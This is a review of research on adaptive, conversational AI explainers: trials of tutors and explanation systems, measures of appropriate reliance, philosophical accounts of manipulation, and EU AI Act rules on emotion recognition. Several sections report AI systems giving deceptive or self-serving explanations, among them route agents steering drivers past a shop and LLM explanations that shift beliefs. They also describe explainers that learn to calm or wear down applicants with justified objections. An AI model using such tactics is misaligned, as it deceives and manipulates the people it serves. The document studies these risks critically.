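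The assistant waited until people had finished reading. In early tests it had offered help during the passage, but Danry and colleagues found that it often interrupted at bad moments and frustrated readers, even when it had correctly identified a difficulty. An explainer that adapts step by step has to choose when to help as well as detect difficulties. It could wait for the end of a sentence or section, but by then the job seeker might have misread everything that depended on the point she had missed.

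### Recent trials of language-model tutors

Studies of language-model tutors have larger samples, but few trials isolate the effect of adapting to the learner. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) reviews the human studies and concludes that such tutors can improve learning under some conditions. It also warns that a tutor may collect information about a learner without using it to choose what to do next. *Learning Context Matters* (2026) similarly criticises research that assumes a prompt or access to information about the learner will produce personalisation.

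*The learner who does not learn* (2026) found that optimising a language model for a measure of adaptivity made its tutoring worse. A developer who trained an explainer to receive high ratings for co-construction would run a similar risk, since in the Llama trial those ratings rose without any improvement in comprehension.

Two randomised trials come closer to isolating the effect of adapting help to the learner. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kinder and colleagues with 269 trainee teachers in Germany, who had to justify a teaching recommendation. Trainees given adaptive feedback wrote better justifications than those given static feedback, but the effect was small, accounting for less than 2% of the variation in quality. They also wrote longer texts in the next task, found the feedback more useful, and spent more time on each word of it. Some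 of the benefit may have come from trainees taking the feedback more seriously because it was about their own work.

*Turning Errors into Successes* (November 2026) tested personalised explanations. After a practice question, some learners saw only the correct answer, some also got a generic explanation, and some got a personalised explanation as well as the generic one. Learning was very similar in all three groups. The researchers found no evidence that adding the personalised explanation improved learning. The generic explanation did not reliably improve learning over the correct answer alone either, although participants rated explanations as more effective.

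Another group had a tutor that took the initiative when they made a mistake. It asked questions that helped them find the answer instead of explaining it, and they resolved 64% of their errors this way. This group learned more than the others, which the researchers had not expected.

The tutor used wrong answers to identify confusion, so it didn't have to infer it from a face or a pause. It also gave help without leaving learners to decide whether they needed it. Both features support a modest version of social XAI, in which the system gives people a task and steps in when they get it wrong. But these learners also had to think more than those who only read an explanation. A yoked comparison would be difficult because questions about somebody else's mistake might make no sense. The researchers could instead give everyone the same questions about the most common mistakes, which would show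 how much of the gain depended on responding to the individual.

### The trials side by side

"Monitored" in this table includes information that a system collected before the explanation. A dash means that there is no comparable result.

| Trial | What the system monitored | Comparison | Objective understanding | Subjective understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAPE-PM, 199 people | Smileys, typed questions, typing behaviour, silence | Shorter fixed explanation without questions | Higher with the full version | No difference |
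| Robrecht and colleagues, 2023 | User feedback | Static adaptation; no adaptation | Both adaptive versions better than none on general understanding; only the dynamic one on deep understanding | – |
| Axelsson and Skantze, 2019 | Listener feedback | Non-adaptive robot | No effect on retention | – |
| Axelsson and Skantze, 2023, 43 people | Speech, head movements, gaze | Fixed robot presentation | Better on general questions, worse on details | No significant difference in confidence |
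| D'Mello and colleagues, 2012, 48 students | Looking away | Same tutor without reactions to gaze | Better on deep reasoning, for high-aptitude students | – |
| D'Mello and colleagues, yoked trial, 104 students | Eye movements linked to mind wandering | Questions timed to another reader | No overall difference | – |
| Fichtel and colleagues, 277 people | Typed messages | Same model with a plain prompt | No difference | No difference |
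| Danry and colleagues, 36 people | Gaze while reading | Similar assistant without gaze | Better recall; no significant gain in definitions or concepts | No clear difference |
| *Learning from How Users Interpret* | Past behaviour | Order fitted to another user | Higher | – |
| Kinder and colleagues, 269 trainee teachers | The learner's written answer | Static feedback | Slightly better justifications | – |
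| *Turning Errors into Successes* | Mistakes in practice questions | Correct answer, with or without generic and personalised explanations | Higher with guided correction; no gain from personalised explanations | Explanations rated more effective than the bare answer |

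## Trials in which the thing explained is an AI's decision

Experimenters can check everything an explainer says about Quarto or sleep against a rule book or a textbook. An AI's decision is harder to explain correctly, because most explanation methods only approximate the model and can be wrong about the case the user is looking at. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), a study of 340 people, used cases chosen so that the explanation agreed with the AI's prediction 90% of the time, so a participant who followed the explanation perfectly would still have predicted the AI wrongly in one case out of ten.

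People also use the two kinds of explanation differently. Someone learning Quarto wants to play it, so believing everything the explainer says is a good strategy. The job seeker has to decide whether to follow the recommendation, contest it or have a mistake in her file corrected. If the recommendation is bad, a good explanation should make her less willing to follow it. Neither the SNAPE-PM trial nor the one with Llama 3.1 tested whether explanations had this effect.

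### Questioning an income model

In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) tested whether people understand a model better when they can choose what to ask about it. The model, a random forest, used details such as age, occupation and investments to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Participants first judged ten people's incomes by intuition alone. Then, in each of ten training cases, they made a guess, saw the model's prediction and the explanations, and predicted the model's answer for a slightly altered version of the same person. Finally, they returned to the first ten people and predicted the model's answers without help.

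One group got a static report with every explanation for the case. The other got the same explanations one at a time by clicking on questions, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if a single attribute changed. The two groups' intuitions were about equally good, but the interactive group predicted the model better at the end (p = 0.004, apparently from a one-sided test). The published test statistic implies that a random member of the interactive group would outscore one from the static group about 65% of the time. Unlike in the SNAPE-PM trial, unequal content cannot explain the difference. The groups' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly.

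Mindlin and colleagues analysed only 107 of their 200 participants. They excluded, among others, people who justified their final answers with "work-life balance", an attribute with random values that had no influence on the prediction. They intended this as an attention check, but an attentive person can also misunderstand the model this way. If one format led to more such mistakes than the other, excluding these people would distort the comparison.

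It is also hard to say who gained most, because the researchers compared the 15 highest and 15 lowest final scorers and did not rank anyone by improvement. High scorers typically asked which attributes mattered most, then explored what would happen if one of them changed. Low scorers more often began with single attributes and stopped sooner. Across the interactive group, asking about particular attributes correlated with the final score at .51, though keener participants may have asked more.

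High scorers used the question about changing one attribute more than any other question, but both high and low scorers rated it the least useful. A system that learned from ratings which explanations to offer might have dropped the most helpful one. The system in this trial gave explanations only when people clicked for them and did not learn from ratings. The result therefore supports question-driven explanation but doesn't show whether monitoring people would help further.

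### Preferred formats and wrong turns

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2025) compared the explanations people liked with those that helped them catch an assistant's errors. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks. At each junction, a digital assistant suggested a direction and gave a reason. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and the reasons for those mentioned something irrelevant, such as the weather. The researchers had taught participants to watch for irrelevant reasons.

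The explanation was a sentence, a picture with the important areas highlighted, or a decision tree. In the first study, 30 people used all three. They liked sentences best and trees least, and they followed wrong advice less often with sentences than with highlighted pictures. Trees took longest to read, but people made the fewest mistakes in a row with them. There was no sign that each person did best with the format they preferred.

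In the second study, with 60 people, the assistant adapted the format during the drive. One version favoured the formats that the person had rated well, and another favoured those with which she had made fewest wrong turns. A balanced version combined the two:

chance of each format = λ × (chance based on her ratings) + (1 − λ) × (chance based on her mistakes)

A neural network predicted which way she would turn. The weight on her ratings, λ, was high when the network predicted a correct turn and low when it predicted a mistake, and the rest of the weight went to her record of mistakes. In an invented example, if trees had a 10% chance based on her ratings alone and a 60% chance based on her record of mistakes alone, she would get a tree 15% of the time at λ = 0.9 and 55% of the time at λ = 0.1.

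People followed wrong advice less often with the balanced version than with the ratings-based version (p = 0.02) or random formats (p = 0.03), but the ratings-based version received more approval at the junctions. An explainer that adapts to what its users like can therefore leave them worse at judging advice.

The balanced version did not do significantly better than giving everyone sentences, the best format from the first study. Silva and colleagues conclude that adapting could let designers skip such a preliminary study. That may be true, but the study had too few people for a non-significant difference to establish that the two approaches are equally good.

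The assistant also needed to know the correct turn to count mistakes, but an employment service that knew the correct recommendation would simply give it. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand and marked the false ones with a telltale word, which makes errors much easier to spot than they would be in practice.

### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Correct reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, and an overall score can hide a failure in one of the two. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations that did not adapt to the user raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of incorrect advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations made people more willing to agree with the AI, which helps only when the AI is usually right. If the advice is right 70% of the time, these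 figures imply that the overall rate of correct reliance rises from about 61% to 64%, but if it is right only 30% of the time, the rate stays at 49%.

A better measure is the share of right advice that people accept minus the share of wrong advice they accept. An explanation that raises both shares by the same amount leaves this difference unchanged.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) includes the figures needed to calculate it. Each of the 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then again after seeing the prediction of an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw no explanations. The other groups got explanations through either a dashboard, a conversation with a fixed set of questions, a version of that conversation steered by the user's own criteria, or an open-ended conversation run by GPT-4.

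| Explanations | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 43% | −8 |
| Dashboard | 50% | 71% | −21 |
| Fixed questions | 60% | 77% | −17 |
| Fixed questions, steered by the user's criteria | 52% | 74% | −22 |
| Conversation with GPT-4 | 48% | 89% | −41 |

The first column of percentages covers cases in which the person started out wrong and the AI was right, and the second covers the reverse. Compared with no explanation, every kind of explanation made people significantly more likely to abandon a correct decision for wrong advice, but only the conversation with fixed questions made them significantly more likely to accept correct advice. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

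The steered conversation is the closest of these to an adaptive explainer. Before seeing the advice, each user named the three features of the application that had mattered most to her, and the conversation then directed her to how the AI treated them. This took account of her reasoning about each loan but didn't check whether she had understood. The steered conversation made no significant difference to trust or correct reliance.

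People who talked to GPT-4 were also significantly worse than people with the other interfaces at naming the features that mattered most to the loan model. He and colleagues added this group after the others, so this comparison is less reliable than the rest. They suspect that fluent answers strengthened the illusion of explanatory depth. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment with a similar result, in which people took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of judging its content. Today's models would probably describe the loan model's reasons more accurately than GPT-4 did, but they also write more persuasively.

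### Adapting to trust during use

Adapting during use worked better in an experiment that aimed explanations at people who trusted the AI too little or too much. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed illnesses from lists of symptoms. Each participant solved 30 problems, first alone and then with an AI's advice. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

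These ratings predicted whether people accepted the next piece of advice. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore had the AI add an explanation supporting its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8.

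In one of the experiments, 60 people answered science questions with help from a small version of Llama 3.1. Half of them got these additions.

| | No additions | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected, when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct decisions, when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice rose from 16.5 to 31.8 points at these moments. In earlier experiments with a simulated assistant, giving supporting explanations with every problem helped less than giving them only when trust was low, and giving them every time made the doctors' decisions less accurate. These results are some of the best evidence that adapting an explanation to a person's current state can help more than giving everyone the same one.

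Part of the benefit may come from slowing people down, because participants had to wait 15 seconds before deciding when a supporting explanation appeared. In a separate experiment, a ten-second pause without any new information reduced acceptance of wrong advice among people with high trust. This agrees with *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review that found mixed results for attempts to improve reliance but positive effects from some methods that make people deliberate. The additions could also affect people's trust, so the low-trust moments in the two groups may have come from different kinds of people, which makes the comparisons less reliable.

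The system relied on people to report their own trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the history of the interaction, but none of their five methods reached an F1 score above 0.5 (1 would be perfect) for detecting either low or high trust. Participants also found out after every problem whether the AI had been right. The job seeker may not know for years whether the care course was a good idea, and she has no series of 30 recommendations to learn from.

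In the experiments with the simulated assistant, a random draw decided whether its answer would be right, and GPT-4o had written reasons for every possible answer. The reasons therefore could not have accurately described how the assistant chose. They still helped people decide when to accept its advice, presumably because an argument about biology helps someone judge a biology question. People may therefore get better at deciding when to rely on an AI without learning anything true about it.

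Other researchers propose adapting explanations to workload. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) describes a hypothetical search-and-rescue drone with an overloaded operator. The system infers low trust from the operator's heart and brain signals and switches to short spoken messages such as "Clear path detected. High certainty." It returns to detailed pictures once the operator is less busy. Giving busy people shorter messages is sensible, but the scenario treats low trust as a fault to repair. If the drone has misread the path, the operator is right to doubt it, and a confident message would make matters worse.

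### Personalising advice beforehand

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) personalised an AI's advice using information they had collected about participants before the conversation. The 240 participants ranked three similarly promising shares, discussed them with the AI, which argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and then ranked them again. The researchers varied whether the AI matched its style to the person's personality and whether it framed its arguments around their circumstances and values, but kept the recommendation and the evidence the same.

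Matching the style had no reliable effect on the rankings. When the AI tailored its arguments, 59.2% of people reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not, and the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking roughly doubled. People noticed that the AI had influenced them, but they did not rate it as more correct, trustworthy or intelligent.

No ranking was objectively correct, so the experiment cannot show whether personalisation improves reliance, but it does show that tailored arguments can sway people strongly without giving them better evidence, and that ratings of the AI may not reveal this influence. The profile-based ordering in *Learning from How Users Interpret* greatly improved comprehension, so personalising beforehand can help people understand an explanation. Designers would have to measure separately whether it also makes people follow bad advice.

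### Tying the explanation to records

Giving an explainer records to work from can limit what it makes up. Provenance is the record of which data a system used and what it did with them. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (Kalo, Guha and colleagues, 2025) presents a chatbot that uses provenance to explain a program that learns to describe a category from examples.

In the sample conversation, the category is Oscar-winning actors. Leonardo DiCaprio and Meryl Streep are positive examples, and Keanu Reeves and Harrison Ford are negative ones. The software adds the data sources and extraction method to a language model's prompt, and the model answers the user's questions. When the user asks about actors who won an Oscar for something other than acting, the chatbot replies that the records don't cover such cases.

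Admitting this gap is better than inventing an answer, but the records show only where the examples came from, not why the program settled on a particular description. Two winners and two non-winners differ in many ways besides their awards, so an account of the criterion could fit every record and still be wrong about the program. The prototype also responds to the user's questions without testing what she has understood, so its co-construction is currently close to ordinary question answering.

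Kalo and colleagues propose automating the evaluation because they consider trials with people unfeasible for so many kinds of user and task. One language model plays a user, such as a business strategist or a curious citizen, and another scores the conversation on seven criteria, including clarity, correctness and suitability for that user. In a first test, six characters discussed ten learned descriptions for three turns each. On a five-point scale, average scores ranged from 4.2 to 5.0 for correctness and from 3.2 to 4.0 for engagement. They envisage using hundreds or thousands of characters, and want to find out whether the scores match performance on real tasks.

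Simulated users are useful for testing software. They can ask the same question in 500 ways, expose contradictions between the explainer and its records, and reveal whether an update has broken something, but they can't show that people learn from the explanations. A language model playing a curious citizen already has information about what an Oscar is. If it accepts a bad explanation, that is evidence of how language models respond to persuasive text, and people may respond differently. The judge may also reward a fluent falsehood, especially if it has no independent information about how the explained program works. Kalo and colleagues themselves warn that the characters do not necessarily substitute for human behaviour.

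### A test that a false explanation would fail

Some results from the trials on everyday topics also hold when an AI's decision is being explained. Letting people choose what to ask can help them understand a model, as it may have helped them learn Quarto. People's ratings of their own understanding are as poor a guide with an AI as with a board game. Systems do better when they adapt to what people report or get wrong than when they have to guess. But the everyday trials provide little evidence about reliance on an AI, and in the loan experiment, explanations led people to give up correct decisions.

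In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained a model of bicycle rentals on too little data so that it would make systematic mistakes, such as predicting higher demand in strong wind. Participants therefore could not do well just by trusting the model's predictions. They practised on 16 cases with help from either a chatbot or a page of written questions and answers. They then predicted rentals without that help and answered questions about how the model behaves and where it goes wrong.

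| | Chatbot | Written answers | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model behaves | 50% | 47% | 20% |
| Where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% |

Participants' own predictions were off by an average of 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model's. The chatbot had no significant advantage on any measure. Kruschel and colleagues expect a much larger sample to give a similar result, but the results from only 42 people mean the chatbot could plausibly be anywhere from 7 points worse to 13 points better at helping people find errors.

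The important questions are those about where the model goes wrong. If a chatbot gave people a convincing reason why demand rises in a gale, they would be satisfied with the explanation and miss the error. However, people may be able to spot this mistake with common sense, so a stricter test needs a fault they are unlikely to notice unaided.

The employment service could plant a fault in a copy of its recommender, for example by giving too much weight to clients' postcodes. Volunteers would get explanations of several of this copy's recommendations, then judge 40 new ones without the explainer. The fault would have changed 20 of the 40. Each volunteer's score would be the share of sound recommendations they accepted minus the share of faulty ones they accepted.

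A volunteer would score 0 for accepting all 40 recommendations, as someone might if the explainer had convinced them that postcodes reflect the demand for carers, and also for rejecting all 40 after becoming suspicious of everything. A volunteer who accepted 17 of the sound recommendations and 5 of the faulty ones would score 60 points. Volunteers would also have to name the fault, because a good argument about careers could improve their choices without improving their understanding of the recommender. A group without explanations would show how much people notice by themselves, and a group given explanations adapted to somebody else would show whether the adapting had helped.

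## Ethical and legal objections to reading the explainee

An explainer that can tell what makes a person hesitate can use that knowledge to inform or persuade her. Alpsancar and Klenk (2026), in *The Risk of Manipulation and Deception in sXAI*, accept that explanations can protect people from manipulation by AI, but argue that social XAI carries its own risks. The explainee takes part in the explanation, and the system behaves like a person. Both make the system look trustworthy, whether or not its explanations are adequate, so it may persuade her more than other XAI would.

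### What adapting adds to persuasion

A chapter in Rohlfing and colleagues' handbook examines adaptivity as a means of manipulation, separately from social interaction. For example, a lender that sends the same letter to everyone it turns down for a loan has to choose its reasons without knowing what a particular applicant doubts. An adaptive system can give an applicant one reason, observe her reaction and try another.

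Suppose, with invented numbers, that any wording has a 20% chance of making an applicant drop a justified objection. The letter makes one attempt, so 20% of such applicants drop the objection. If a system can make four attempts and they are independent, 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, will drop it. The system has more influence even though none of its wordings is more persuasive than the letter, because it can detect whether the applicant still objects and keep trying until they stop.

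An explanation system can manipulate people without lying to them. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, discuss the "disagreement problem": several explanations may be possible for the same decision. A lender could tell one applicant about her income and another about her short credit history, and defend both accounts. Outsiders can compare standard letters and notice a pattern, but if every applicant gets a different text, it is much harder to show that the lender gives timid applicants different reasons.

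Nobody has to plan this either. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) examines how a system might manipulate people without its designers intending it, and lists incentives, intent, covertness and harm as the concepts that definitions of manipulation depend on. Incentives matter most here. If a lender trains its explainer to reduce complaints, the explainer will come to use wording that draws fewer complaints, even if the staff only wanted clearer letters. Tekkesinoglu's *When Explanations Deceive* (2026) likewise traces deceptive explanations to technical limitations, human biases and organisational priorities as well as to malice.

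### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. One popular answer is that the influence is hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defend a version in which the target isn't aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. A lender that secretly tracked applicants' hesitation would be manipulative by this standard, which suggests that the lender could easily fix the problem by telling them about the tracking.

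Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that disclosure isn't enough to prevent manipulation, because people can manipulate each other openly. In an example from Barnhill, a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels her trip, even though she can see exactly what he is doing. An applicant might also know that a system is monitoring her and still give in to its influence.

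A second account holds that manipulation bypasses reason, for example by working through fatigue or flattery. This covers a system that wears people down, but does not easily cover one that offers only true and relevant reasons, chosen for their effect. The applicant properly weighs each reason she hears, but the system leaves out the one that would have helped her.

Klenk's own account is the indifference view, which he later applied to explanations of algorithms in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (Klenk, 2023). On this view, an influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective but the influencer didn't choose it in order to reveal reasons to the other person. Suppose a company explains its algorithm by video only because it wants to make a good impression. That is manipulative even if the video happens to be informative, but it wouldn't be if the company had chosen video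 because people learn better that way.

The three accounts lead to different verdicts on three systems a lender might build. With the second and third systems, the lender tells applicants what the system does and why.

| The lender's system | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly tracks hesitation and uses it to make the real reasons clearer | Possibly manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
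| Openly picks whichever true reasons make applicants give up | Not manipulative | Probably not manipulative | Manipulative |
| Openly repeats itself until applicants are too tired to object | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |

The indifference view fits adaptive explainers best because it concerns why the system chose a particular sentence, which the developers of a program such as SNAPE-PM can look up. It also applies without evil intent, as in one of Klenk's examples, a recommender system set to show whatever holds people's attention.

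However, on this view, whether influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's motives, not the result. On the reading Klenk adopts, an honest attempt to reveal reasons is not manipulative even if it leaves everybody confused, and a cynical attempt is manipulative even if it informs them by accident. Applicants also have reason to care about the result, so a lender with good motives still has to test whether people understand.

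Fixed explanations can raise the same worry, so adaptive systems make an existing problem worse rather than create it. Wang argues that publishing what the American FICO credit score rewards, such as paying bills on time, leads people to accept its norms as natural and stop asking whether the score is fair. He calls this manipulation because it exploits their vulnerability. Klenk replies that an unfair score would stay in place without the publicity, so the publicity doesn't make borrowers worse off. He agrees, though, that it can be manipulative if the operator publishes the information to shape borrowers' behaviour and not to show them reasons.

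### A wary user can push back

Alpsancar and Klenk also see an advantage in interaction, because a skilled user can steer an adaptive explainer towards an explanation that is relevant and adequate for her. Being suspicious helps her do this. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue that distrust may be justified when the social context gives people good reason to believe that a system serves interests opposed to theirs. An applicant may have such a reason if the lender saves money whenever somebody doesn't appeal.

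Unlike someone reading a letter, the explainee can ask the system for the exact figure it used and what would have to change for the answer to be different. She can also rephrase the question and compare the replies.

The reply works for people who know what to ask. Alpsancar and Klenk concede that it demands a lot of skill and conflicts with the promise that AI will save people effort. Kary Främling told Umeå University that people whose loan applications fail lack the means to absorb the explanations on offer. Social XAI is supposed to help these people, but they are poorly placed to question it.

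An applicant also reveals her suspicions to the system each time she challenges it, and a system built to maintain trust could respond by calming her down. A lender could use Srinivasan and Thomason's method, which adds supporting arguments when trust is low, to counter distrust that is fully justified. Challenges work much better if the system has to answer from records that it cannot select or reword.

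### A lender notices hesitation

Suppose an applicant earns €2,000 a month. The lender's file lists €900 of monthly repayments, or 45% of her income, which is over the 40% limit. The file is out of date because it still includes €250 for a car she finished paying off in the spring. Her real repayments are €650, or 32.5%, so she should have passed.

An explanation system tells a loan applicant that it can't offer her the loan because her existing commitments are too high. She begins to type, deletes the text and stops. The system detects her hesitation and rephrases the refusal.

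In one version, it asks whether anything looks wrong and then lists each loan with its monthly payment, the total, and the 40% limit. She spots the car loan and asks the lender to correct the file.

In the other version, it tells her that being turned down is frustrating, that too much debt can be very stressful, and that many applicants do better after waiting six months. She closes the window. Every statement may be true, and the tone is kinder than in the first version. But *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes among its tactics putting someone in an emotional state that makes an option seem more appropriate than it is. Here, worry about debt makes giving up feel prudent, although the refusal rests on a mistake.

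The first version gives her a way to check the decision, while the second gives her only a reason to stop thinking about it. Whether she accepts the refusal doesn't distinguish them, because if her file had been correct, she would also have accepted it after the first version, and rightly. For any rephrasing, a lender can ask whether its system would still choose that wording if it made justified objections more likely.

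The most important design choice for enforcing the difference is what the developers reward. If they reward short conversations or few appeals, the system will gradually become more like the second version. They could instead plant errors in test files and reward explanations that help volunteers find those errors.

The lender could also set the content of the explanation before the conversation starts. The system could still change the wording, order and examples, but it would have to give every applicant the same main factors and their own figures. This would prevent the system from switching to a more convenient explanation when an applicant objects. It would also limit co-construction, because the applicant could add topics but the system could not drop any.

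When an applicant shows signs of hesitation, the lender should make the route to an appeal more prominent. It should not share those signs with its sales and credit departments, since an applicant who hesitates over a refusal may also accept a more expensive loan. It should also store each version of the explanation so that an auditor can compare what hesitant and confident applicants received.

### Evidence that empty explanations persuade

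An experiment on route planning best demonstrates the danger. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people maps with several routes, each marked with its travel time. Participants chose a route, received a recommendation from an AI agent, and chose again. The agents acted like a navigation app paid by a shopkeeper to send traffic past the shop, so they typically recommended a longer route. Their explanations gave no genuine reason to take it.

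| Agent | Explanation | Changed route | Would install it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | Long, true and uninformative text about traffic and topography | Over 43% of the time | 40% |
| Contrastive | Comparison with worse routes only | Over 43% | 38% |
| Statistical | General formulas for travel time | 15% | 6% |
| Sociable | Flattery about the user's "discerning taste" | 18% | 4% |

All but six participants changed their minds at least once, and 88% wanted one of the agents in their car. The contrastive result is awkward for XAI because Miller's review recommended contrastive explanations. Masters and colleagues conclude that knowing what people want from an explanation also means knowing how to deceive them.

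The experiment gives less support to concerns about social cues. The sociable agent did much worse than the two most persuasive ones, and hardly anyone wanted to keep it, but this may only show that crude flattery from a navigation app puts people off. None of the agents adapted to individual users. An adaptive agent could have learned which style worked on each person, but the experiment doesn't show how much it would have gained by doing so.

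Some participants might have changed their minds without any explanation. Masters and colleagues tested another agent that also made a self-serving recommendation but only ranked the routes by speed in a plain table. People switched 10.7% of the time with this agent. If that is roughly the effect of a bare recommendation, flattery added about 7 percentage points and the one-sided comparison added more than 32.

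Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, also found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. The case against conversational style is mostly theoretical. Maeda (2024) describes how chatbots use personal pronouns, affirmations and the conventions of conversation to appear as companions, which encourages people to trust them, but this is a conceptual analysis that doesn't test the effect. The loan experiment by He and colleagues can't isolate the effect of conversational style, because GPT-4 also differed from the dashboard in other ways.

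### What the EU's AI Act allows

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's recitals justify the ban by the imbalance of power in these settings and the systems' weak scientific basis, including their limited reliability. The poor results for faces and gaze support the second reason.

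The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which the Act defines as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, data must also allow or confirm a person's unique identification to count as biometric. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the Commission's guidelines apply the Act's wider definition, although one of the Act's recitals calls for a reading in light of the GDPR. Many systems that infer emotions from a face can't identify whose face it is, so they would fall outside the ban under the narrower definition.

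The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

The Act doesn't settle whether confusion is an emotion. Its recitals list eleven emotions, including surprise, embarrassment and satisfaction. Confusion isn't one of them, but the list is not exhaustive. The recitals exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue, as well as the mere detection of an obvious expression, such as a frown, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A system may therefore register that a student frowned, but it is not allowed to conclude that she is annoyed.

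Inferring that she hasn't followed the last sentence falls somewhere between these. A developer could argue that not understanding is a lack of knowledge, not a feeling. But many psychologists treat confusion as an emotion that accompanies learning, and the guidelines favour a broad reading of the ban. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the guidelines treat attitudes as equivalent to emotions so that nobody can evade the ban by changing the terminology. The ban would then cover part of what researchers who study listener feedback try to detect, since acceptance and agreement are attitudes.

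The guidelines' examples support the same conclusion but do not settle it. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the guidelines prohibit schools from using emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. The adult-education platform EPALE lists eye-tracking in online exams as permitted if it only detects unauthorised material and infers no emotion. By analogy, a gaze-based tutor that estimated only which line a student had misread might be lawful, but one that estimated her frustration would not be. A school would be unwise to rely on that distinction before a court has confirmed it.

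The guidelines place emotions inferred from written text outside the ban, but HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the ban includes emotions inferred from keystrokes. SNAPE-PM uses both kinds of evidence. Its smileys and typed questions would be allowed in a classroom, but it also estimates cognitive load from typing speed and deletions. The legality of that estimate would depend on whether mental effort counts as an emotion. The developers could avoid the question by removing the estimate.

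Lenders are in a different position because, as Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains, the ban protects workers and not customers. A call centre may therefore track its callers' emotions by voice. It is less clear whether the ban protects the job seeker. The guidelines extend "workplace" to recruitment and "education" to training institutions and admissions, but an employment service that recommends training is similar to both and does not clearly count as either.

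Even where the ban doesn't apply, Article 50 of the Act requires whoever uses an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. The Act defines these systems as ones that identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, which is broader than the wording of the ban because it includes intentions. If the lender's system inferred from an applicant's voice that she was about to object, the lender would have to notify her even if confusion isn't an emotion. Freshfields reads the guidelines as extending the ban to intentions too, while the Future of Privacy Forum considers the point unclear.

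Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties, such as risk management, that apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include emotion recognition where it is lawful and, as FEDIL notes, credit scoring. The law did not postpone the duty to notify people. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains that it delayed only one transparency duty, the marking of AI-generated content, and only for systems already on the market. As of December 2026, a lender that reads applicants' emotions from their voices therefore has to tell them, but has another year before the high-risk duties apply.

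The GDPR applies in the meantime. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken several GDPR principles by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees in recorded calls. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions but did not classify the voice data as biometric, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The GDPR also limits organisations to the personal data they need for their purpose. A lender would find it hard to justify a camera if it could learn as much from a button, and the evidence suggests that it would often learn more from a button than from faces or gaze.

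The emotion rules depend mostly on the sensor and the setting, so they don't cover a lender that wears applicants down using only what they type. Article 5(1)(a) separately bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only where they materially distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. One abandoned complaint might not meet that standard.

### The right to an explanation

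EU law also gives lenders a reason to care whether people understand. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles a person to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because it applies only to high-risk systems, the postponement leaves it uncertain how far anyone can use the right before December 2027.

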